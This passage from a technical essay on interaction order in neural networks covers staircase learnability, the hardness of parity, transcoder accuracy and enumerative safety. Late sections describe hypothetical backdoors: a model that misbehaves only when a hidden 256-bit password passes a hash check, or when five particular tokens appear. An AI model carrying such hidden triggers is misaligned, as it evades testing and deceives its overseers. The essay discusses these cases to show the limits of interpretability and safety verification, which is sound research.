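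The U-shaped curve is therefore compatible with the evidence for low degree but doesn't support it. The two lines of research also examine different masks. The +1/−1 coefficient on a pair of words averages over all masks. For a text of 400 words, about 95 percent of random masks keep between 179 and 219 of the other 398 words. That range is in the middle of Deng and colleagues' scale, where they found the weakest interactions.

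We can therefore learn little about almost complete texts from the results of Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues. The strong interactions that Deng and colleagues found in such texts could come from pairs of words or from much larger sets. Both lines of research include DistilBERT models trained on film reviews, so computing the purified score for short reviews would be a practical way to find out.

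## Can training find low-order layers for a high-order target?

Training can find low-order layers for a high-order target if each layer improves the network's predictions as it forms. Otherwise training usually fails, even when suitable layers exist. For example, every layer of the parity tree has order 2, but none of the gates before the last correlates with the answer, and gradient descent doesn't find them.

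Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the average error on the training examples. If a partial solution doesn't reduce that error, gradient descent doesn't steer the weights towards it.

### Climbing a staircase

Consider the function

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

of inputs that are +1 or −1. It has order 3, and each term adds one variable to the term before. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, prove that a deep network can learn functions of this type efficiently.

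Each neuron in the network squares a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant. If u and v are +1 or −1, then (u + v)²/2 − 1 = uv, so a neuron can multiply two inputs. It can also copy one input by multiplying it by a constant 1. Training adjusts one neuron at a time.

1. The output starts at 0, so the mean squared error is 3, with 1 from each term. A neuron that receives x₂ and 1 could output x₂, but x₂ has no correlation with the target, so the neuron stays at 0. A neuron that receives x₁ and 1 learns x₁, which lowers the error to 2.
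2. The network still has to learn x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. A neuron that receives x₁ from the first neuron and x₂ from the input learns their product, which lowers the error to 1.
3. A neuron that receives x₁x₂ and x₃ learns x₁x₂x₃, and the error falls to 0.

Each neuron has order 2 in its inputs, and the output has order 3. The same neurons could compute a target of x₁x₂x₃ alone, but this procedure would not find them. Neither x₁ nor x₁x₂ correlates with that target, so the first two neurons would stay at 0.

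Abbe and colleagues compared the two kinds of target in an experiment with 30 inputs and a more standard five-layer ReLU network. The network easily learned a staircase of ten terms, from x₁ up to x₁x₂…x₁₀, picking up the terms from lowest order to highest. When they trained it on x₁x₂…x₁₀ alone, it learned nothing useful. Both targets have order 10, and low-order layers can compute both.

The difference is easier to understand as a search for the ten relevant inputs out of 30. With the single-term target, there are 30,045,015 possible sets of ten, and only one has a product that correlates with the target. With the staircase, the search can find one input at a time, which takes at most 30 + 29 + … + 21 = 255 checks in total.

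The theorem applies to targets with the staircase property, meaning that every term of order 2 or more contains another term with one variable fewer. Training time is then at most polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of terms and a bound M, chosen so that every non-zero coefficient has a size between 1/M and M. The AND of 20 bits has this property because it has a term for every subset of its variables. But it has over a million terms, with coefficients smaller than one in a million, so the bound on training time is too large to be much use.

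The proof also assumes that the connections are sparse and random, that the layers are trained in sequence, and that small weights are set to zero. The experiment suggests that these simplifications aren't essential. This kind of training could also explain some of the staircase pattern that ProxySPEX found in trained models.

### How large a step can training take?

In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) allow each term of the target to combine variables from several earlier terms, rather than extend just one, as long as it adds at most one new variable. For two-layer networks and targets that depend on a few of the d inputs, they prove that this condition is necessary for learning with a number of examples proportional to d. It is also nearly sufficient, except for some symmetric functions.

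| Target | Most new variables in one step | Meets the condition |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | Yes |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1 | Yes |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ | 2 | No |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | No |

The second function in the table has order 4 and meets the condition, while the third has order 2 and doesn't. A lower-order target can therefore be harder to learn.

In a later paper, *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) call the number in the middle column the leap. They conjecture that training time grows roughly as d² for a leap of 1 or 2, and as d to the power of the leap for larger leaps. For 100 inputs, ignoring constants, this gives 10,000 for the first function and a million for the last. They prove a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks and normally distributed inputs, under additional technical conditions.

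### A polynomial inside another polynomial

Similar results exist for real-valued inputs. Suppose the target is g(p(x)), where p is a polynomial of degree k in d inputs and g is a polynomial of degree q in one variable, so the target can have degree kq. Wang, Nichani and Lee prove in *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that a three-layer network can learn a large class of these targets from about dᵏ examples.

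Kernel methods, which fit a weighted sum of features chosen before training, need about d^(kq) examples because they must learn the target as a single polynomial of degree kq. With d = 100, k = 2 and q = 3, they need 10¹² examples and the network needs 10⁴, ignoring constants.

The network can learn from far fewer examples because it can estimate p from the labels before it has learned g. Under the theorem's assumptions, the degree-k part of g(p(x)) is close to p(x) times the average slope of g. If g(z) = z³, the slope is 3z², which averages 3 when z has a standard normal distribution. The best degree-k polynomial approximation of g(p(x)) is then about 3p(x).

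Fitting this approximation in the first stage of training takes about dᵏ examples. The second stage only has to learn g, a function of one variable, and the number of examples this takes hardly depends on d.

The argument requires several assumptions:

- The inputs follow a standard normal distribution.
- The polynomial p is a sum of about d independent parts of similar size, so its values are also approximately normal. It has no components of degree lower than k.
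- The average slope of g is not zero. This excludes g(z) = z², whose slope 2z averages 0.
- The two stages train different sets of weights, while the weights on the raw inputs keep their random initial values.

Wang and colleagues also trained all the weights together on a target with k = 3 and q = 3. When the number of inputs, d, was between 16 and 40, the network needed roughly d³ examples to bring the error close to zero. For 40 inputs, d³ is 64,000, whereas the kernel formula gives 40⁹, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁴. As the number of examples grew past d³, the correlation between the network's intermediate feature and p approached 1, so the network had learned the intended first step.

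In this experiment, p was a sum of cubic functions of single inputs, so its interaction order was 1. The number of examples needed to learn it depended on its ordinary degree, which was 3. For real-valued inputs, a low interaction order therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature can be learned from few examples.

Depth can still reduce the number of examples needed when the network also has to learn its first-layer weights. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (Dandi, Pesce and colleagues, 2025) studies targets that first reduce d inputs to a smaller number of hidden variables. In one example with about √d hidden variables and a cubic polynomial, the paper's theorem gives a sample size of about d^1.5 for a three-layer network trained one layer at a time. A kernel method needs about d² examples to learn even the quadratic part.

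### Later layers can correct earlier ones

Training the layers in sequence makes these proofs easier, but it can give the early layers the wrong features. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, illustrate the problem with the target

x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)².

Ideally, the early layers would learn x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴, and a later layer would use this result to compute the squared term. But if the early layers train alone, they fit the best polynomial of degree 4 to the whole target. This might be

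(x₁² + √0.1 x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴,

which contains x₃ because the early layers are trying to account for part of the last term. A later layer that builds on this feature inherits the error.

When all the layers train together, the later layers gradually learn the last term. The early layers no longer have to account for it, so x₃ disappears from their feature. Allen-Zhu and Li call this backward feature correction.

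A network of L layers with squared activations can provably learn certain targets of degree 2ᴸ in time polynomial in the number of inputs d. Kernel methods need a number of examples or steps that grows as d to a power proportional to 2ᴸ. The targets must have the same layered structure as the network, with fewer features at each level. Each level must also contribute much less to the output than the level before, so that the lower levels are clear enough to learn first.

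The depth L must grow more slowly than log log d, so the degree grows more slowly than log d. For a million inputs, log₂ d is about 20. The theorem covers degrees that grow without limit, but much more slowly than the order of the parity tree.

Experiments on image classifiers show the same kind of correction. Allen-Zhu and Li trained only the first layer of AlexNet for 80 epochs, until its features stopped improving. When they then trained all the layers together, the first-layer features improved again. In other image classifiers, training one layer at a time gave much lower accuracy than joint training, and in moderately wide networks trained this way, adding layers beyond the third did not improve accuracy.

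### Neural Low-Degree Filtering

*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simplified model of how each layer selects its features. Let z be the vector of activations from the previous layer, and let y be the label, shifted to have mean 0. The procedure for each layer has four steps.

1. Average y × z over the training examples. This gives the direction with the strongest linear correlation with the label.
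2. Average y × zzᵀ to get a matrix C, whose entries measure how strongly the product of each pair of activations correlates with the label.
3. Keep the linear direction and the eigenvectors of C with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value.
4. Project z onto these directions, then apply random weights and a non-linear function to produce the next layer's activations.

After the last layer, the method fits an ordinary linear or logistic model to the activations.

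For example, if the label is the XOR of two bits written as ±1, then y = s₁s₂. Neither bit alone correlates with y, but C has 0 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. Its eigenvectors point along s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂, whose squares differ by 4s₁s₂ = 4y. The first layer therefore finds the directions from which the next layer can compute XOR.

Dandi and colleagues derive the procedure from gradient descent with very small initial weights. Early in training, each update to a neuron's weights is approximately a fixed vector plus a multiple of C times the current weights. Repeated updates amplify the directions in which C has large eigenvalues.

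In this model, depth helps only if each new set of activations contains another low-degree signal. The signal must also exceed the random variation in the training sample, which shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Other things being equal, a signal half as strong needs four times as many examples to detect.

In one solvable case with d inputs, about √d hidden features are quadratic in the inputs, the next feature is quadratic in those, and the label is a function of that feature. Neural Low-Degree Filtering needs somewhat more than d^2.5 examples, while a method with fixed features needs about d⁴ to do better than guessing. For 100 inputs, d^2.5 is 100,000 and d⁴ is 100 million.

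The researchers also tested the method on classifying CIFAR-10 photographs as animals or vehicles, comparing it with gradient descent in fully connected and convolutional networks. The method matched or exceeded gradient descent when there were few training images, and early in training even when there were more. Gradient descent did better with enough data and training steps. Joint training needed less data and fewer steps than layerwise training to overtake the method.

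In four-layer networks trained one layer at a time, each layer's features moved towards those selected by the filtering method while that layer was training. Joint training didn't produce such clear stages. In a separate test of the filtering method, individual features became stable at close to the predicted number of examples.

These results support the method as a model of early feature learning, at least on this simple task. Its derivation assumes layerwise training with very small initial weights, and the method omits backward feature correction and correlations among three or more activations. Dandi and colleagues present it as a tool for understanding training rather than a competitive way to train networks. They leave attention layers to future work.

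### Why parity is hard to learn

For the parity of three bits, all the averages in the first layer of Neural Low-Degree Filtering are zero, because the label s₁s₂s₃ is uncorrelated with any single input or product of two inputs. The same is true for the parity of 1,024 bits. If the last gate of the parity tree already had its two inputs, each the parity of 512 bits, the method would find their product at once because it equals the label. But the labels would not lead the method to build those inputs.

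Ordinary gradient descent has the same difficulty. A network with one hidden ReLU layer can compute the parity of m bits exactly with m + 1 neurons. But Shoshani and Shamir (2025) prove, in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, that gradient descent on such networks, with random initial weights and added noise, will almost certainly make no meaningful progress unless the number of steps or another parameter is exponentially large in m.

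The gradient for a neuron depends on how strongly its on/off state correlates with parity. For a gate with equal weights, this correlation can be fairly large. The squared top coefficient of a 50-out-of-100 gate, calculated earlier, is 0.0016. But Shoshani and Shamir show that if the weights are drawn from a normal distribution and there is no threshold offset, the average squared coefficient for m bits is below 6e^(−m/4), or about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ for 100 bits. So although useful weights exist, a random starting point almost never provides a noticeable gradient towards them.

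This theorem covers one hidden layer and a loss that measures only the correlation between the output and parity. An older argument applies to deeper networks. The parities of different sets of bits are uncorrelated, so an average over examples contains very little information about which set the labels depend on. *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning* (2020) explains that noisy gradient descent therefore fails on the class of parities unless it has exponentially many steps or exponentially precise gradients. This argument shows only that each algorithm has some parity it fails to learn, whereas Shoshani and Shamir prove hardness for every sufficiently large parity.

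Some learning methods can learn parity efficiently. Gaussian elimination, which treats each example as an equation, can identify the relevant bits from a number of examples proportional to the number of inputs. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that gradient descent on single examples or small batches can also learn parity from carefully constructed initial weights. Parities of a few bits are learnable too, but *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) reports a widespread belief that the number of steps needed to learn a noisy parity of k out of n bits must grow as n to a power proportional to k.

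The input distribution matters as well. Suppose each bit is +1 three quarters of the time, so its average is ½, and write it as ½ + t. The parity of three bits becomes

(½ + t₁)(½ + t₂)(½ + t₃),

which contains ¼t₁, ½t₁t₂ and t₁t₂t₃, so it is a staircase in the new variables. For ten bits, the coefficient on each single variable is still 1/512, but for 1,024 bits it is 2⁻¹⁰²³, far too small to detect. Abbe and colleagues expect their theorem to extend to biased parities of about log n bits.

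### Supplying the intermediate steps

Labels for the intermediate results can replace the missing signal. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) considers training examples that each have many labels. An image labeled "car" might also have labels for wheels, windows and curved lines.

The labels must form a hierarchy. First-level labels are simple functions of the input, and labels at each later level are simple functions of lower-level labels. Here "simple" means that a polynomial of degree at most K, with coefficients of limited size, is positive when the label is true and negative when it is false.

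Daniely proves that layerwise gradient descent on a residual network learns all the labels in polynomial time if K is constant. The algorithm doesn't have to be given the level of each label. But every training example must include the correct value of every label, and Daniely acknowledges that real datasets usually provide only one label per example.

The parity tree meets the theorem's conditions if each example is labeled with the outputs of all 1,023 gates. Every label is then the XOR of two inputs or two lower-level labels, so K = 2 and there are ten levels. Gradient descent can't learn the target from its final answers alone, but these labels split it into a series of two-variable problems. The same approach works for any polynomial-size circuit whose gates have few inputs, including circuits for cryptographic functions.

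An intermediate label can describe several gates at once. In one version, each label is the majority vote of a random selection of gates from the same level, with some votes reversed. Daniely shows that enough of these labels also make the circuit learnable. He suggests that the internet may give language models a similarly rich mixture of simple and complex labels, but the theorem doesn't cover this.

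### What order should one expect in trained layers?

These results give a reason to expect trained layers to contain features that gradient descent can find through low-order correlations, but they don't imply that each layer's map has low order. For example, the 50-out-of-100 gate has exact order 100, but most of its variance is at order 1, so training can detect a signal from each input separately. Neural Low-Degree Filtering limits the order of the correlations it uses to choose directions, but not the order of the non-linear function it applies afterwards.

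Low-order layers in trained models may also be partly a selection effect. Researchers usually study tasks that models have learned, and gradient descent is more likely to learn tasks with useful low-order signals. Such layers are therefore weak evidence that the task has no other kind of solution, or that a different training method would also find a low-order one.

Learnability doesn't limit the end-to-end order either. A staircase can include every input, and intermediate labels make even the parity of 1,024 bits learnable.

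One also can't infer the end-to-end order from the number of layers. Daniely's proof uses many network layers for each level of the hierarchy, because a label has to become very accurate before the next level can use it. With a million training examples, the theorem requires at least 510 layers per level, or more than 5,100 for the parity tree. Ten layers of order 2 could compute the function, so most of the others would only make existing features more accurate.

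## What can be listed and predicted from each kind of claim?

An exact description of every layer determines everything a network can do, but it may not reveal whether a particular behaviour is possible. A bound on end-to-end order would make that easier to check if it held for every input. For large language models, researchers have neither an exact description of the layers in readable features nor a useful bound on end-to-end order.

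### Enumerative safety

The difference matters for enumerative safety, a proposal to rule out a behaviour by checking all of a model's features and finding none that could produce it. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, explains that ordinary testing isn't enough because people want to know that a model will never manipulate them, whereas machine learning usually measures average performance on familiar kinds of input. With a complete set of features, researchers could check a finite list instead of an endless supply of possible inputs. Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

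For example, if researchers could identify every component of a network and none were related to bioweapons, the model probably couldn't tell anyone how to make one (*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). Formal verification would go further by proving mathematically that the model satisfies some property on every input in a given distribution.

A list of single features would rarely be enough to tell whether a model is dangerous. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes features for deception, power seeking and dangerous information in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, but doesn't treat their existence as evidence that the model is dangerous. Even a harmless model needs some representation of deception to recognise a scam. The paper suggests studying the circuits that include these features.

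Harmless features can also combine into something dangerous. The 2023 essay *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* compares features to atoms, which are a poor guide to the danger of the molecules they form. A model's awareness of its own situation, for instance, might consist of features for the date, its location and its users' needs. The list therefore has to include combinations of features, and its length depends on how large those combinations can be.

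### How long is the list?

The largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that Ameisen and colleagues trained has 30 million features, which form about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ pairs. On an average token only 235 features are active, and they form 27,495 pairs.

Most of these pairs probably never occurred even in the training data. The CLT was trained on about 16 billion tokens, just enough for each pair to occur once if none repeated, but common pairs recur constantly.

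For end-to-end claims, suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens and the output has order at most 5 in them. There are about 8.3 × 10¹² sets of one to five tokens. These sets cover only a single prompt, in which each token is either present or masked. A list for all prompts must also specify which token is at each position, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 it would have about 2.6 × 10³⁶ entries.

| Scope | Pairs of CLT features | Sets of up to five tokens |
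|---|---|---|
| One token | 27,495 | Not applicable |
| One prompt of 1,000 tokens | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ | 8.3 × 10¹² |
| All prompts of 1,000 tokens | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 2.6 × 10³⁶ |

The layerwise list is shorter in every row, but it contains connections rather than interactions. Connections are enough to compute a transcoder feature, which depends only on its incoming weights, bias and threshold. An interaction involves at least two sources and a target, and 30 million features form about 4.5 × 10²¹ triples. The pair count in the bottom row also omits the different routes that attention can provide between the same two features.

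### Interference weights

Many of the connections on the layerwise list may have no function. A transcoder has far more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. For example, take three features that lie in a plane at 120° to each other, and suppose that the next layer only has to copy them. Ideally, each copy would receive a weight of 1 from its own feature and 0 from the others. But the dot product of any two directions is −½, so the first copy receives

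x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃,

and the other two follow the same pattern. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the copies receive 1, −½ and −½. ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two features are both active, their copies come out as ½ instead of 1. The overlap does no harm as long as the features never occur together.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls weights like the −½ interference weights. In a toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions, interference weights and useful weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not separate them. Removing a weight and checking whether the model gets worse is more reliable, but it requires a separate test for every pair of features. Olah and colleagues worry that a large model may need billions of features, and one billion features would form about 5 × 10¹⁷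 pairs.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) found interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer. Its 2.9 million parameters become about 331 million weights when written as connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. To complete "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

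Removing the 70 percent of weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, or 1 percent in perplexity, but left about 99 million weights for a one-layer model. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90 percent of the total benefit from helpful weights would take about 2.4 percent of all the weights, or 8 million, which is still more than the number of parameters in the original model. They conclude that identifying interference is necessary but not sufficient for reading a model's global circuits, and that a better choice of features may be needed.

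For larger models, Ameisen and colleagues use a filter that takes less compute. It scales each weight by how strongly the two features are active together, so a pair that is never active together scores zero, however large its weight. This removes much of the interference, but it also removes connections through which one feature always keeps another inactive. These could include some of the connections that suppress the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

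Interference weights pose a further problem if the aim is to rule out a behaviour on every input, because they may be one cause of adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. In the three-feature example, an attacker would look for an input that activates two features at once. Olah and colleagues think it quite likely that alignment research can ignore interference weights, though they aren't fully convinced. A guarantee that covers deliberate attacks would have to account for them.

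### The case for layerwise claims

The case for layerwise claims rests on four premises.

1. **Exact layer maps determine the whole function.** Anyone who knows what each layer computes can work out the output for any input by applying the layers in order. This is true by definition.
2. **People can inspect a low-order layer.** The addition features are a good example, since a table of 55 lookup features covers every pair of final digits. The premise also requires a limit on size, because a network with enough order-2 layers can compute anything.
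3. **Claims about behaviour reduce to claims about circuits.** Olah thinks this is likely to be possible with sufficient effort, but nobody has done it for a whole language model.
4. **People who know a mechanism can change it.** Experiments that suppress features and change the answer support this on a small scale. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes that looking inside models might make it possible to block jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) systematically, instead of finding them by trial and error.

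The best objection is that a network may not be readable as a whole even if each of its steps is. For example, a network could behave well unless the prompt contains a certain 256-bit password. To check for the password, it applies a cryptographic hash, a function designed to be hard to reverse, and compares the result with a stored value. Two-input gates can compute the hash, so no step needs an order above 2. Someone who understood every gate still couldn't work out the password, or even whether one exists.

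Circuit satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether any input makes a circuit output 1. It is NP-complete, so an efficient method for all circuits would make it possible to efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Exact knowledge of the layers therefore determines the answer but does not necessarily give a practical way to find it.

This is a worst case, and particular circuits can be much easier. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* points out that people already apply formal verification to large programs, including versions of the Linux kernel. But programmers can organise their code to make a proof possible, while gradient descent does not optimise for this.

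The password example also shows an advantage of layerwise claims. An inspector could see that the network checks for something and what happens if the check succeeds, and could then delete the check. Testing the network from outside would almost certainly never reveal the check, because there are 2²⁵⁶ possible passwords.

### The case for end-to-end claims

One argument for end-to-end claims is that they directly describe behaviour, which is what people need to limit. Researchers can also test these claims on the original model without a transcoder. *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* similarly argues that if a map of a model's functions shows that it can hack, it is unclear what this adds to an ordinary test for that ability.

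An exact bound on end-to-end order would also limit the number of tests needed to determine the function, whereas low order in every layer would not. The coefficient for any set of inputs is an alternating sum of the function's values on the subsets of that set, so a function of order at most 5 is determined by its values on input combinations with at most five ones. With 1,000 binary inputs, 8.3 × 10¹² tests would be enough to determine the output on all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, which would take 96 days at a million tests per second.

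But the bound has to be exact, because the prediction can multiply small errors. Even for a function of order 1, the output with all 1,000 inputs on is the sum of the 1,000 outputs with exactly one input on, minus 999 times the output with none on. An error of 0.01 in the output with none on would change the prediction by about 10.

The most serious objection to relying on end-to-end claims is that measurements in trained models support only low-degree concentration. Concentration is an average, so it can miss the exceptions that safety often depends on. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that compressing a model into its core features loses the rare cases that matter for safety.

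For example, suppose a model misbehaves only when five particular tokens appear at five particular positions. If all 50,000 tokens were equally likely, this would happen in about 3 of every 10²⁴ prompts. The trigger has order 5, so an exact bound of 4 would rule it out, but a claim that 99.99 percent of the variance lies at order 4 or below would not rule it out. Low order alone does not make a model safe, since a single-token trigger has order 1.

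End-to-end claims also usually cover only one run of the network, which produces one token. A model that writes out its work can use earlier tokens as intermediate results. To find the parity of 1,024 bits, it could write out the result of each XOR gate in the chain. Each new token has order 2 in the text so far, but the last of the 1,023 results has order 1,024 in the original bits. A model that can look things up or run programs can also do part of its computation outside the network.

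### Readable layers are not yet exact

Researchers have an exact map of every layer because they know the original network's weights, but that map is not in readable features. Transcoders provide more readable features but are less exact. The normalised reconstruction error was 11.5 percent for Ameisen and colleagues' largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on their 18-layer research model, and 21.7 percent for the 30-million-feature CLT on Claude 3.5 Haiku. A search through the features could miss any mechanism in the part the CLT fails to reconstruct.

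When the CLT replaced all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model, with no correction for errors, its top prediction matched the original model's on 50 percent of prompts. Small errors could produce this result if they build up. If each of the CLT's 17 layers independently had a 96 percent chance of preserving the prediction, all 17 would do so half the time. (Real errors are not independent, so this is only an illustration.)

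The 50 percent figure comes from a demanding test. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80 percent confident. Easier tests give higher figures:

- *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses transcoders to reproduce the changes that turned a base model into a reasoning model. Their top prediction differed from the reasoning model's on 9 to 14 percent of tokens. But many tokens are easy to predict, and even the unmodified base model agreed on 61 percent.
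- *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 percent agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on prompts from the memory tasks it studies.

These results suggest that transcoders can be accurate on a limited task, but ruling out a behaviour also requires accuracy on unusual inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, reports that the usefulness of interpretability methods for AI safety is still debated, and recommends treating them as one safeguard among several.

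The problem can also arise in image generators. *DifFRACT*, which replaces 32 MLPs in one, warns that small errors in each block can add up over 16 layers and four rounds of image refinement. It therefore tests the complete replacement model as well as the individual transcoders.

The layerwise case depends on predicting the effects of changes as well as matching outputs. When Ameisen and colleagues compared the local replacement model with the original network, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. With a cosine similarity of 0.8, the error must be at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, whatever the size of the predicted effect, so most of the error at that layer came from mispredicting the effect's direction.

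Over further layers, the direction gradually became less accurate, and the errors in size sometimes became enormous. Depth collapse can't be the whole explanation, because per-layer transcoders had similar problems. Their squared error was lower than the CLT's after one layer, but in the largest transcoders it grew slightly faster over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the CLT's skip connections may help by shortening the paths along which errors build up.

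Their individual case studies were more successful but tested less precise predictions. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and checked whether other features and the output moved in the expected direction. Such results are reasonable evidence that a mechanism exists. To show that no other mechanism could produce a behaviour, researchers would need accurate predictions for any feature, all the way to the output.

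### Too many paths through attention

Attention makes it harder to list the steps between distant features. At each layer, information can stay in the residual stream or pass through one of the attention heads. With 12 heads per layer, there are 13 options at each layer and 13¹⁰, or about 138 billion, routes through ten layers, not counting the choice of token positions. Kamath and colleagues note that cross-layer transcoders don't solve the problem, because the number of routes still grows exponentially with the distance between two features.

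An attribution graph can include the total effect of all these routes without listing them, because matrix multiplication adds them up. But the total doesn't show which heads carried the information, so it can't explain why they attended where they did. On another prompt the heads might attend elsewhere, which would change the total.

Kamath and colleagues avoid the long routes by describing the residual stream with a new set of features at every layer. Each edge then crosses only one layer, so for ten layers of 12 heads there are 10 × 13 = 130 options to list instead of 138 billion routes. They also considered replacing the attention layers or their outputs with features, but in both methods errors built up from layer to layer and came to dominate the graphs.

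The method they chose has a different drawback. Its edges pass through the original MLP layers, which are nonlinear, whereas transcoders keep the steps between features linear. An edge may therefore describe only how the network responds near one prompt.
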